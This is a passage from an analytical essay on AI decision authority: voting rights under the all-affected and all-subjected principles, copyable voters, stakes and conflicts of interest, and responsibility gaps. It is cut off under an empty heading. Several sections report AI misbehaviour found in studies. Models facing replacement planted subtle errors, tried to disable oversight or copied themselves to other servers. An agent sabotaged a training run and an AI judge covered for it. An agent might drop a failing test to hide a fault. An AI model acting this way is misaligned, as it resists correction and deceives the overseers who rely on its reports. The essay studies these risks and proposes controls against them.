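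Limiting the principle to human beings would exclude the virus, but the limit would be arbitrary unless something about being human explained it. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls a similar argument against AI rights "noxious bigotry" because it would exclude even an AI system with the same psychological and social life as a person. A better approach is to ask which properties make an interest count. Basl contrasts teleo interests with psychological interests, which something has because it has a mind. Theorists disagree about how much of a mind psychological interests should require.

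The political theorist Kim Angell argues that the interest that qualifies someone to vote is the interest in leading an autonomous life, which requires the ability to form and pursue projects of one's own. This criterion fits existing electorates well, and it would admit a future AI system that could form, revise and pursue a plan of life. But it seems to exclude too many. Small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot make such plans, so the principle implies both that they cannot vote and that their interests do not count politically. Yet a council deciding whether to close a primary school ought to consider the pupils' interests.

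A lower bar is the capacity for conscious experience, which makes it possible for things to go well or badly for someone. Children and many animals meet it, but viruses do not, and neither do today's AI systems if, as is usually assumed, they experience nothing. With this lower bar, having an interest that counts no longer guarantees a vote. Supporters of the all-affected principle usually want to give people influence over what happens to them, but a dog cannot use a vote to influence anything, so people have to take its interests into account. A conscious AI system that could not follow an election would be in the same position. It could be harmed, and those who governed it would owe it consideration, but it would not benefit from having a vote.

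Becoming more competent does not bring an AI system closer to having a stake in the outcome. On this view, a system that allocates hospital beds perfectly but experiences nothing has no more claim to a vote than one that allocates them at random.

### What it takes to be subject to a law

Under the all-subjected principle, having a say depends only on being bound by the decision, so the principle seems to avoid questions about inner life. Arash Abizadeh defends a version that gives a say to everyone the state coerces, because coercion invades their autonomy. But coercion is one way of affecting people, so this version starts to resemble the rival all-affected principle. Raz and other legal philosophers also think law could exist without force behind it. A more promising version gives a say to any candidate the law places under an obligation. Being under an obligation may require legal personality,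 the ability to comply, or the ability to recognise the law's authority.

Something has legal personality if the law treats it as having rights or duties. Companies have it, and so do infants, even though infants cannot sue on their own. New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, and the European Parliament suggested in the same year that sophisticated robots might one day have "electronic personality". The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that an algorithm could in effect obtain personality without any legal reform, by taking sole control of a company. Little therefore prevents a legal system from recognising an AI system as a person in this thin sense. But this kind of personality is not enough for a vote, since the river has it and cannot vote. Requiring legal personality is also circular, because the principle is supposed to determine whom a legislature must include, yet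 the legislature decides who has legal personality.

The ability to comply excludes the river, since nothing can be obliged to do what it cannot do. AI systems are a harder case. A 2017 study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law found that compliance was hard to ensure because the rules are sometimes vague or in conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid white line to get past a broken-down lorry, for example, and no rule lists every such exception. Language models are much better at this kind of interpretation than the programs of 2017. They sometimes exceed limits that they appear to understand, as the tests of OpenAI's models showed, but this requirement calls only for the ability to comply, and people who break a law are still subject to it.

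The most demanding requirement comes from Raz's view that law claims legitimate authority over its subjects. On this reading, the law can claim authority only over someone able to accept that claim. To an observer from another planet, the rarity of murder would look much like the rarity of jumping off tall buildings, but people have different reasons for avoiding each. They don't jump because they would fall, but many obey a law at least partly because it is the law, which they regard as entitled to direct them. A car that stops at red lights only because its training penalised it for driving through them is more like a person avoiding a fall. To be subject to law in Raz's sense, an AI system would need to distinguish legitimate authority from mere power, which requires moral concepts.

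A language model can write a good essay on whether a tax is legitimate. Some philosophers think a machine that behaved in every way like a moral agent would be one, while others deny that such behaviour would amount to moral agency in the relevant sense. If the first group is right, and a machine could recognise legitimate authority without having any experiences, it would meet the conditions of the all-subjected principle, but the reason for the principle would not apply to it. Theorists want those subject to a law to share in making it because being ruled without a say threatens their freedom. If nothing matters to the machine, it loses nothing by being ruled without a say. Both principles therefore seem to need two further conditions, that things matter to the voter and that the voter is able to take part. AI systems are rapidly becoming more able to take part, but that is not evidence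 that anything matters to them.

### Voters that someone can copy

Even an AI system that met both conditions would create a problem for elections, because someone could quickly copy it to gain votes. Suppose a town votes by 12,000 to 10,000 to close a chemical plant. If AI systems can vote and the plant's owner can copy one that agrees with him, he needs 2,001 copies to reverse the result. Parents also raise new voters, but this takes nearly two decades, and children often vote differently from their parents.

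Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker, which points to one vote for the whole group. But after five years, a copy that works in a hospital and a copy that works in a bank may know and want different things, and it is hard to say when each should get its own vote. If the test were a difference in opinions, the plant's owner could gain votes by giving every copy some harmless opinion of its own. An electoral authority could prevent this by limiting how many new AI voters anyone may create in a year, but it would then have to either refuse a vote to some systems with as good a claim as those admitted or forbid people to create them.

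Schwitzgebel considers the objection that an AI system could not be a person because it could be copied. He replies that some AI systems might depend on processes too fragile or uncontrollable to copy, and that being one of a kind is less valuable than the objection implies. This is a good reply about moral status, because a woman with an exact duplicate could still feel pain. It does not help with elections, where the problem is that somebody can choose how many voters there are and what they are like.

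### Emma, and systems that might be persons

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional case in which denying an AI the vote seems plainly wrong. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds a computer emulation of a human brain from scans of thousands of volunteers. The emulation, Emma, eventually becomes as capable as an ordinary adult and, according to the best science of the time, conscious. OpenMind makes her safe by testing her in simulated worlds, erasing her memories, and altering her mind whenever she makes choices it does not like. It then sells the labour of her copies. Emma cannot vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord, and OpenMind does not let her develop political views in case they annoy customers.

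Bradley and Saad count this disenfranchisement as one of ten wrongs that OpenMind does to Emma, because rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say over the social arrangements they live under. They think that appointing a welfare officer to defend her interests within OpenMind may be necessary but is far from sufficient, because Emma is also subject to laws and institutions outside the company. OpenMind also could not ensure that every copy of her ended up in a country that represented her.

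Giving Emma a vote would not solve the problem either. In the story, when she begins to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. Her vote would be partly the company's if it edits her convictions, and OpenMind can make as many copies of her as its computers can run. The vote would be her own only if the company stopped shaping what she thinks, which Bradley and Saad believe it could hardly do while still making sure that she is safe. So the vote may be the last of Emma's rights that anyone could usefully restore.

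Emma is an easy case in one respect, because the story stipulates strong evidence that she is conscious. Schwitzgebel writes about AI systems of "debatable personhood", which people could reasonably think might be persons or reasonably think fall far short. He defines a person as someone who deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, including rescue, legal protection and the right to vote, where these suit the person's situation and capacities. He expects such systems to exist, perhaps soon, and argues that they will leave people with a terrible choice. People may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice if they give these systems full rights, and may gravely wrong their equals if they refuse.

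Giving a partial vote to AI systems that might be persons can be wrong whether or not they are persons. Suppose a country has a million such systems and puts the chance that they are persons at 10 per cent. If it gives each of them a tenth of a vote, it either gives machines the voting weight of 100,000 citizens or gives a million persons only a tenth of a vote each.

The choice is less stark for rights that take less from other people. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests like a human being's would be enough to require a justification for how OpenMind treats her. Their argument is persuasive about pain, because sparing her pain may require only some money and inconvenience. But a vote also gives its holder power over others, so granting one by mistake harms other citizens by making their votes count for less. It would be reasonable to protect a possible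 person from suffering well before letting it help to govern. If it is a person, though, excluding it in the meantime is an injustice, so this approach reduces Schwitzgebel's dilemma without resolving it.

The public may push for AI systems to be treated as persons before there is good evidence that they are. Schwitzgebel imagines a chatty robot that patrols a shopping mall and, when a man attacks it with a crowbar, falls to its knees and begs a shopper for protection. He assumes experts would be right to deny that the robot is a person, but expects some people to believe it is one.

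### Something to lose

Many human institutions rely on the idea that people take more care when a mistake would cost them something. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, American regulators generally required firms that bundle loans for sale to keep at least 5 per cent of the credit risk, in the hope that they would stop bundling bad ones. The reasoning is simple. Suppose an extra check costs the decider effort worth *k* and lowers the chance of a loss *L* by *d*. If the decider bears a share *s* of the loss, it will make the check only when

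*sdL* > *k*.

In the refund shop, an extra check might take a clerk effort she values at £2 and lower the chance of wrongly paying out £40 by 10 percentage points. The check is worth £4 to the shop on average, but the clerk will make it only if she bears more than half of the loss from a wrong payout.

This argument for having a stake applies better to people than to software. The clerk skips the check because she would rather do something else. The refund system has no such preference, and how thoroughly it checks depends on its training and the computing time it is allowed. The shop and the developer decide how much to spend on those, so the incentive that matters is theirs. A developer that pays nothing for its system's mistakes has less reason to prevent them, whatever the system itself might lose.

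The argument is stronger if AI systems come to pursue their own goals. Salib and Goldstein consider systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough to threaten people but not certain to defeat them. The law now treats AI systems as property, so their owners may delete or reprogram them at will. A fine or criminal penalty would add no deterrent for a system that already expects to be deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

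| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side doesn't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

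Promising not to delete AI systems would not, on its own, reliably prevent conflict. Such a promise shifts some of people's gain to the AI when people press their advantage and the AI does not fight back. The AI must receive more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. Because keeping the promise would leave people with less, the AI also has reason to suspect that they will break it later.

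Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Property rights let it keep what it earns, and the right to sue discourages people from extorting it. In the model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3 and leaves them free to trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. An AI with wealth and trading partners also has something to lose, so the law can threaten it with penalties, which is one part of holding anyone accountable.

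The result depends on both sides valuing the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the model and say that it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. That is true only of slight discounting. If each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − *δ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A chance of 1 in 1,000 that trade will end after any given exchange would limit the total to 3,000, and attacking would pay better again. Larger gains from each exchange would relax the condition, but no number of exchanges can make up for a future that either side expects to be too short.

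Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other limits. Even in their final game, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since neither side wants to be the only one trading. People must also continue to have something worth buying. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, because people do not need chips to live, but an AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive.

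These rights would give an AI system authority over its own property and contracts, but not over hospital beds, and they would not include a vote. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship hold property and enforce contracts in countries where they cannot vote, and that governments seldom tax them heavily enough to make those rights worthless. But letting a system own property would create a new risk of bribery in any office it held. If it allocated beds, for example, a patient's family could offer it money.

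### Whether judging well requires caring

The argument about judgement starts with the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that following even an ordinary story may require a sense of what guilt, pride or failure would mean for oneself, and that only a being that cares who it is can have that sense. Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishing reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which he understood as deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Someone with judgement cares whether her beliefs about the world are true and will give them up if they turn out to be false. Smith valued reckoning systems but warned against giving them work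 that requires judgement.

For example, a patient's file may say that a 40-year-old woman weighs 7 kilograms. A system that only calculates would estimate her chance of survival from that number. A manager who cared about the woman would realise that the file must be wrong and call the ward.

One objection is that AI systems can also notice an impossible weight. Models that presumably care about nothing have diagnosed difficult cases better than doctors working from memory, and have learned to solve puzzles that were new to them. Smith could answer that in each test, people had already used judgement to choose the cases and define success. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole, which gives this answer some support. But if Smith's case rests on this evidence, the defect is in performance and may disappear as models improve.

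If caring improves decisions, tests of competence can detect the improvement, so there is no need to require caring separately. If caring makes no difference to any decision, patients have little reason to insist on it, except perhaps where they want someone to understand what the decision will do to them, as Susienka argues. Caring could still be evidence of how a decider will act in situations that no test covered. A hospital trusts a devoted nurse partly because she will probably do the right thing in those situations, but it cannot yet draw the same conclusion about an AI system. That is a reason to test the system in more unusual situations and to keep its scope narrow until that testing is done.

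Caring is also different from having a personal stake. A good doctor cares very much whether her patient lives, even if she has nothing to gain or lose herself. Haugeland and Smith ask for something closer to the doctor's concern for her patient than to the clerk's concern for her bonus.

### Why a judge must have nothing at stake

For some decisions, the law requires that the decider have no personal stake. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set aside the ruling in 1852 because of the shares, although nobody suggested that they had influenced him. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the United States Supreme Court overturned a conviction in an alcohol case because the village mayor who tried such cases received a fee, $12 in this instance, only when he convicted.

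The rule for trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit, is just as strict. In *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hold it for the child, although the child could not have obtained it. If trustees could keep such leases, they might not try hard to renew them for the children in their care.

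By this standard, an AI system's lack of personal interests is an advantage. The bed system owns no shares, has no relatives among the patients and has no career to advance. For this kind of work, requiring AI systems to have interests before they may decide would create the conflicts of interest that courts try to prevent.

But an AI system with no interests of its own may still serve someone else's. An insurer can train its system to refuse doubtful claims, and the system will then favour the insurer as reliably as a person paid to do so. The relevant stake belongs to whoever builds, instructs or pays for the system, so rules against conflicts of interest have to apply to them. For example, a court should not let a developer's model decide a lawsuit against that developer, even if the model has nothing to gain.

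Some systems may also behave as if they had a stake in their own survival. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models learned that other systems with different goals would replace them. The models responded by introducing subtle mistakes into their answers, trying to disable oversight, or trying to copy themselves to another server. Such behaviour need not involve feelings, but a model that acts this way is still a poor choice to decide whether the hospital should replace its AI system.

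### A voter, a judge and a company director

These demands for a stake and for its absence are compatible because they concern different kinds of decision. Nobody can disqualify a voter for choosing the party that will cut her own taxes. Her stake is the reason she has a vote, and millions of voters with other interests limit the harm her selfishness can do. A judge decides alone about people who have no vote on the verdict, so nothing offsets any interest he has in it. He shares everybody's interest in living under good laws, so the legal objection is only to a particular gain that would pull him towards one side.

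A company director decides about other people's money, like a trustee, and company law in Britain requires her to avoid conflicts of interest and to declare any interest in a deal the company is considering. Yet companies often pay directors partly in shares, so that they gain when the shareholders do. A stake can therefore help someone act well for others if it rises and falls with those people's interests. Even then it needs monitoring, because a director who plans to sell her shares next year may neglect research that would pay off in ten years.

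Most of the authority that people are now considering giving to AI systems resembles the judge's or the director's. A system that allocates beds or settles a dispute between a shop and its customer should have no stake in the outcome. A system that manages investments could in principle have a stake that matches its clients' interests, but as long as it has no interests of its own, the firm that supplies it must have that stake instead. An insurer could pay the supplier of its claims system according to how many claims the system decides correctly, counting wrongly refused claims as heavily as wrongly paid ones. If the fee depended only on how much money the system saved, the supplier would profit from wrongly refused claims, much as the Ohio mayor profited from convictions.

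## Who answers for the decision

Paying a supplier for correct decisions gives it a reason to build a careful system, but does little for a policyholder whose claim the system has already wrongly refused. She wants an explanation and her money, and she may want someone to be punished for the mistake. These are all forms of accountability, and according to a much-quoted line, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) credits the line to a 1979 IBM training manual.

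The IBM argument depends on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. But people often answer for decisions they did not make. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, English law makes his employer pay, even if the employer chose and trained him well. French law makes parents pay for damage their young children do. A company answers for the contracts its managers sign. A defender of the IBM argument could reply that the driver may also lose his job and the manager her bonus, so both still answer to somebody. The defender could add that we leave few decisions to toddlers and dogs, who can't be held accountable.

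Juries are a harder case because they hold some of the gravest decision authority there is, yet jurors don't answer for their verdicts. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and since Bushell's Case in 1670 judges have had no power to punish jurors for a wrong one. If a jury convicts an innocent person, an appeal court quashes the conviction and the state pays any compensation.

So the missing premise is too strong. A weaker premise is that somebody must answer for every decision, though not necessarily whoever made it. Under this premise, a computer may make management decisions if a person or company can answer for them adequately.

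### Explaining, sanctions and repair

Different parties can provide the three parts of accountability: explanation, sanctions and repair. Suppose an American insurer's system refuses a $20,000 storm damage claim because it misreads the date on a photograph and classifies the damage as older than the storm.

The system can report that the date counted against the claim, and the policyholder can then point out the error. However, the report may not match what happened inside the system, a problem that also arose for Volokh's AI judge. The system also cannot explain why the insurer let it decide claims of this size, or why nobody checked a sample of its refusals. Managers have to answer those questions, as they would if a clerk had misread the date.

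Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, writes that responsible agency includes the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and then defend or change it on the basis of principles, which requires more than reporting what one did. A language model can produce such replies without understanding the criticism, as when it gives way to every angry customer. A useful test would therefore mix sound objections with bad ones and check whether the model can tell them apart.

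Some purposes of sanctions are easier to achieve with software. To prevent a repeat offence, the insurer can withdraw every copy of the system in minutes, whereas dismissing a clerk leaves equally careless colleagues in their jobs. The threat of dismissal can't deter the system, which has no job to lose, but a fine can still deter the insurer.

Repair depends least on who decided, since the insurer can pay the $20,000 either way. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When the case went to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. If the airline had won, he would have been left with a claim against a chatbot, which has no money. But when a mistake in allocating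 beds kills a patient, nobody can repair the harm, and her family will care more about the explanation and the sanction.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

The weaker premise fails if nobody can fairly answer for some decisions. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines produce such decisions. People are normally responsible for a machine because they know how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns may do things that its maker could not have predicted and its operator could not have prevented. This can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed.

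Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon kills soldiers who were trying to surrender, he argued, everyone who might answer for the deaths has an excuse. As Nyholm summarises the argument, the programmers could not fully predict or control what the weapon would do, the commander's orders did not fully determine it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

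Nyholm replies that unpredictability is often no excuse. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does. This argument applies to an insurer that puts an untested system in charge of claims, but not to a hospital that tested its system for a year, kept the means to withdraw it, and then met a failure that no test had suggested. Medicine already has cases like the hospital's. A careful surgeon may lose a patient to an unforeseeable reaction, and most people would not insist that someone must be to blame. AI systems make it easier for an organisation to deliberately put itself in this position by delegating to something it does not understand and asking few questions.

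Nyholm also doubts that most machines act independently enough to create a gap. He starts with a simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. An automated car has more advanced agency, because it pursues its goal within rules and under the supervision of people who can stop it or take over. He sees this as collaboration between unequal partners, in which the people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. He therefore thinks there is much less room for responsibility gaps than Sparrow and others fear.

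Two crashes in 2016 suggest that it may be difficult to get manufacturers to accept the main responsibility for their systems' decisions. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February, the company admitted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Tesla insisted that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Yet both companies promised to improve their technology, which only the manufacturer could do.

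Supervision may also be nominal, as when an agent takes thousands of steps that nobody reads. Nyholm's view still applies, because someone who should have supervised and did not is answerable for that failure. But the view requires organisations to decide who is supervising before anything goes wrong.

### Ways to close the gap

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

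The bed system would fail the first condition if it favoured patients with long medical files, because nobody at the hospital regards a file's length as a reason to give someone a bed. It would fail the second if the engineer who knew about this fault had no say in how the hospital used the system, and the manager who bought it did not know about the fault. Neither condition requires a person to approve each allocation, so a system with final authority could meet both. A system could also fail both even if someone hurriedly signed off on every decision.

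The law can also make someone pay for a loss even if they were not at fault, which is called strict liability. Suppose an improvement to the claims system would cost its developer $1 million and prevent 100 wrongful losses of $20,000 each, or $2 million in all. If victims have to prove that the developer was careless, and only one in five can, the developer expects the improvement to save $400,000 in damages, so it doesn't make the change. If the developer has to pay for every loss, the improvement saves it $2 million and is worth making. Strict liability also spares victims from having to explain how a system with billions of learned numbers went wrong.

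Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Nyholm reports, worry that making manufacturers liable for every crash would discourage them from developing automated cars that would do much good. They also think it unfair to blame the individual user, who cannot be expected to watch the road constantly for rare failures. A user whose car hurts someone has acted no differently from other users and is merely unlucky. They would make all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. This plan would compensate victims, but a flat tax would give nobody a reason to make or buy safer cars. Insurance premiums that rise with a model's accident record would do better at encouraging both.

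None of these payments satisfies someone who wants to see the guilty punished. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm usually look for a culprit. When a robot causes the harm, the robot is not a fit target for punishment, and perhaps no person fully deserves it either. If punishment is good only when someone deserves it, nothing of value is lost when nobody does. But people may still want to punish someone, and Danaher saw a danger that they would choose a scapegoat.

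### The person nearest the machine

When a complex automated system fails, the person closest to the machine is the most likely scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator may take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

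One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but they were used to automation doing most of their flying, and they had to take over just when their speed readings had failed.

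Responsibility is less clear in a more recent case. Bonderud recounts that in April 2024, a Tesla in self-driving mode struck and killed a motorcyclist in the United States. The system required active supervision, but the driver admitted to looking at a phone, and police arrested the driver on charges of vehicular homicide. This driver had more control than the pilots did, since nothing prevented the driver from putting the phone down. Even so, a manufacturer that relies on drivers to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving can predict that many will not.

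The same problem can arise in an office. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments in a seven-hour shift has 63 seconds for each. If she cannot see the customer's order history, and her manager complains when the queue grows, her approval does very little to prevent mistakes but lets the shop blame her for them. It is fair to blame her for a bad payment only if she had the time and information to spot it and could have rejected it without getting into trouble. Green objected to laws that require human oversight partly because they leave people like her to take the blame.

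Spreading responsibility widely is no better. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warned that shared accountability often leads to none, because a whole organisation cannot go to jail. To avoid this, British banks must name a senior manager for each area of the business. If the bank breaks the rules in her area, regulators can penalise her unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it. A shop could similarly name the person who sets the refund system's limits and can switch it off. She never sees the individual payments but, unlike the clerk, she controls how the system works.

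### An artificial trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered how a trust could come to have no human in charge. At first, a human trustee uses a program to help invest the trust's money. Later, the program makes nearly all the decisions and the trustee merely signs the papers. Finally, someone setting up a new trust names the program as trustee, perhaps to save the fees or because she fears that a human trustee would steal the money or overrule good investments.

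The first of two objections Solum discussed is about responsibility. A trustee who breaches her duties has to compensate the trust and may face punishment, but a program seems capable of neither. Solum replied that the program could carry insurance, which might cost less than insuring a human trustee. An insurer would also have reason to examine the program and charge more if it performed badly.

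Insuring an AI trustee is less attractive to insurers when one error can affect many trusts. If one model manages 5,000 trusts worth £400,000 each, and a single fault costs every trust a tenth of its value, the insurer owes £200 million at once. It might refuse cover or require several different models to share the work. Insurance also does not punish anyone. That matters less if the program has no use for money and so no motive to steal, but its developer might have a motive, and the law would need to be able to punish the developer.

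The second objection is that an AI may lack the judgment a trustee needs. A trustee has to cope with changes the trust's founder never imagined and make moral and legal choices, such as whether to settle a lawsuit. For example, a trust might exist to pay a girl's school fees, but she might fall ill and need expensive treatment. A program from 1992 would probably have gone on paying the school. A current language model would detect the problem and could generate arguments for either use of the money, so the doubt now is whether it would reliably choose well. The founder can reduce that doubt by using an AI trustee only when the trust leaves little to discretion, or by requiring it to refer unusual questions to a court.

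In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List suggested that, as a general rule, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have built them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers liability to another party, or both. A moral agent in this sense can judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on that judgment. List started from the example of companies, which the law treats as responsible even though they can pursue goals that no single member chose.

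Solum's insured trustee satisfies the second condition. Since either condition is enough, List's rule would in principle admit a dangerous bed system if a rich enough insurer backed it. The hospital might eventually give the system up because of the premiums, but patients would die in the meantime. Transferring liability can therefore supplement a competence threshold but cannot replace one.

### Consequences that come too late

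*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that making an organisation answer for its AI system, even if the organisation always pays, does not make the system itself fear the consequences of its decisions. The paper's main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by dropping the test that reveals the fault. A scientist tempted to do this would know that it might damage her career, and this would influence her decision. The agent has no career to protect, and although its operators may retrain or restrict it afterwards for hiding the fault, fear of that does not affect its choice.

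DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry. He accepts much of the objection that holding companies liable should be enough, since nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to answer for itself. But liability settles who pays after a failure, and he is asking what stops the harmful action beforehand. In his view, a company's liability has to result in controls around the agent.

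The main control is that no process should be the only one to approve or audit an action it proposes. In the simulation case, one model drafts a change and another examines the change and the evidence. Sensitive changes need separate approval, and the component that carries them out can work only in a confined area. An auditor later reviews the whole sequence of actions, because an agent might weaken the tests or widen its own access through small steps that each look harmless.

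A second copy of the same model may be a poor reviewer. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge with the same objection declined to report the sabotage. He recommends reviewers with different information and goals, preferably from different developers. He admits that models trained on similar data will still share blind spots.

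He is wary of removing the asymmetry by giving AI systems something to lose. Most current systems have no lasting interests to threaten, and a system that had them might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. Threats would make such a system safer only if people could carry them out reliably and without giving it new reasons to evade control.

The asymmetry is real, but it's a weaker reason to withhold authority than it first appears. Fear of punishment is one way to make a decision-maker reliable, and DeBardeleben himself says the pressure on people is often weak. An organisation can put an agent through the same temptation 10,000 times to see what it does, which it cannot do with a scientist. If the agent never drops the test, its lack of fear matters little. The asymmetry matters most when such evidence is poor, because the temptation is too rare to reproduce or the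 agent recognises that it is being evaluated.

### Whether a system could answer for itself

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, October 2026) sets out conditions under which an AI system might be responsible in its own right. Alexander and Simon consider whether the law could recognise some future systems as natural persons, the category that includes human beings, and still require a way to turn them off. They suggest that a candidate should have reasoning ability, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time, and perhaps consciousness. It should also be firmly disposed to act on appropriate moral principles and be able to make and keep promises. Lawmakers would decide which of these to require.

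Reasoning, autonomy and a lasting identity have a moral sense here. On the Kantian view that Alexander and Simon describe, reasoning includes a capacity to take responsibility for one's decisions, so solving difficult problems is not enough. Autonomy likewise includes sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong. They think people can hold a system responsible if it has all three in these senses.

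Lasting identity is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. Alexander and Simon follow John Locke in holding that people can blame someone for a past act, or hold her to a promise, only if she is still the same person. A language model runs as a vast number of short-lived, overlapping copies. If one copy promises a customer a refund on Monday and the developer replaces the model on Wednesday, it is unclear what would be keeping the promise if the refund were paid on Friday. The customer can still hold the shop to the promise, because it is legally the shop's. A robot that did all its thinking and kept all its memories on its own hardware, with no backup, would be easier to identify as the same individual over time. Alexander and Simon judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, and they do not argue for building systems that would.

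Some argue that an AI system could have rights and still have an off-switch, because suspension is reversible. If its operators preserve its learned parameters and current state, the system can resume where it stopped, whereas a person in detention lives through the time and loses it. But because the system loses so little, suspension is also a weak punishment, and two years of it would deter a system only if it had plans for that time.

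Corporate personality is much easier to grant, since governments create companies and can dissolve them, but it could make accountability worse. An insurer might place its claims system in a separate company with $1,000 in the bank. A policyholder who sued that company over a $20,000 loss and won would then collect at most $1,000. A law granting corporate personality would therefore also have to require insurance or make the parent company pay.

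### Lessons from government agencies

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that understand the subject better than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American law controls such bodies. Congress creates agencies to regulate areas such as medicines and air travel, but neither Congress nor the courts can easily judge an agency's technical decisions. Agencies may also drift from their purpose, for instance by favouring the industry they regulate. Caputo writes mainly about using AI systems to govern other AI systems, but his account also applies to the hospital's beds.

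Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so very clearly if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. By analogy, the hospital would have to tell its system what the beds are for, and could keep some questions for people, such as whether age should count. The intelligible-principle standard is loose. The Supreme Court struck down two statutes under it in 1935 but has since accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the public interest, so even "Use the beds to do the most good" might well pass.

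Agencies also have to give reasons for their decisions and consider all the evidence in the record. A court can check that they did so even if it cannot tell whether the decision was correct. The reasons have to be the true ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. Caputo thinks that methods of inspecting a model's workings could eventually reveal its real reasons better than anyone can establish an official's. Until then, the hospital would have to rely on tests like varying the length of a patient's file.

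Before making a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Caputo would have AI systems consider such comments too, partly because the people affected often know things the decider does not. A hospital can consult patients' groups about the instructions its system follows every night, though it cannot consult the public about who gets tonight's last bed.

The analogy is weakest on sanctions. Congress can question an agency's officials in public, and the president can often dismiss them. If a court overturns the bed system's decision, the system faces no penalty, so someone at the hospital has to answer for it, as an agency's head would. Caputo accepts something like this in one of his own examples. An AI system might work out how much risk should trigger a full safety evaluation of a model, but an accountable person might still have to make the final decision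 to accept its proposal.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

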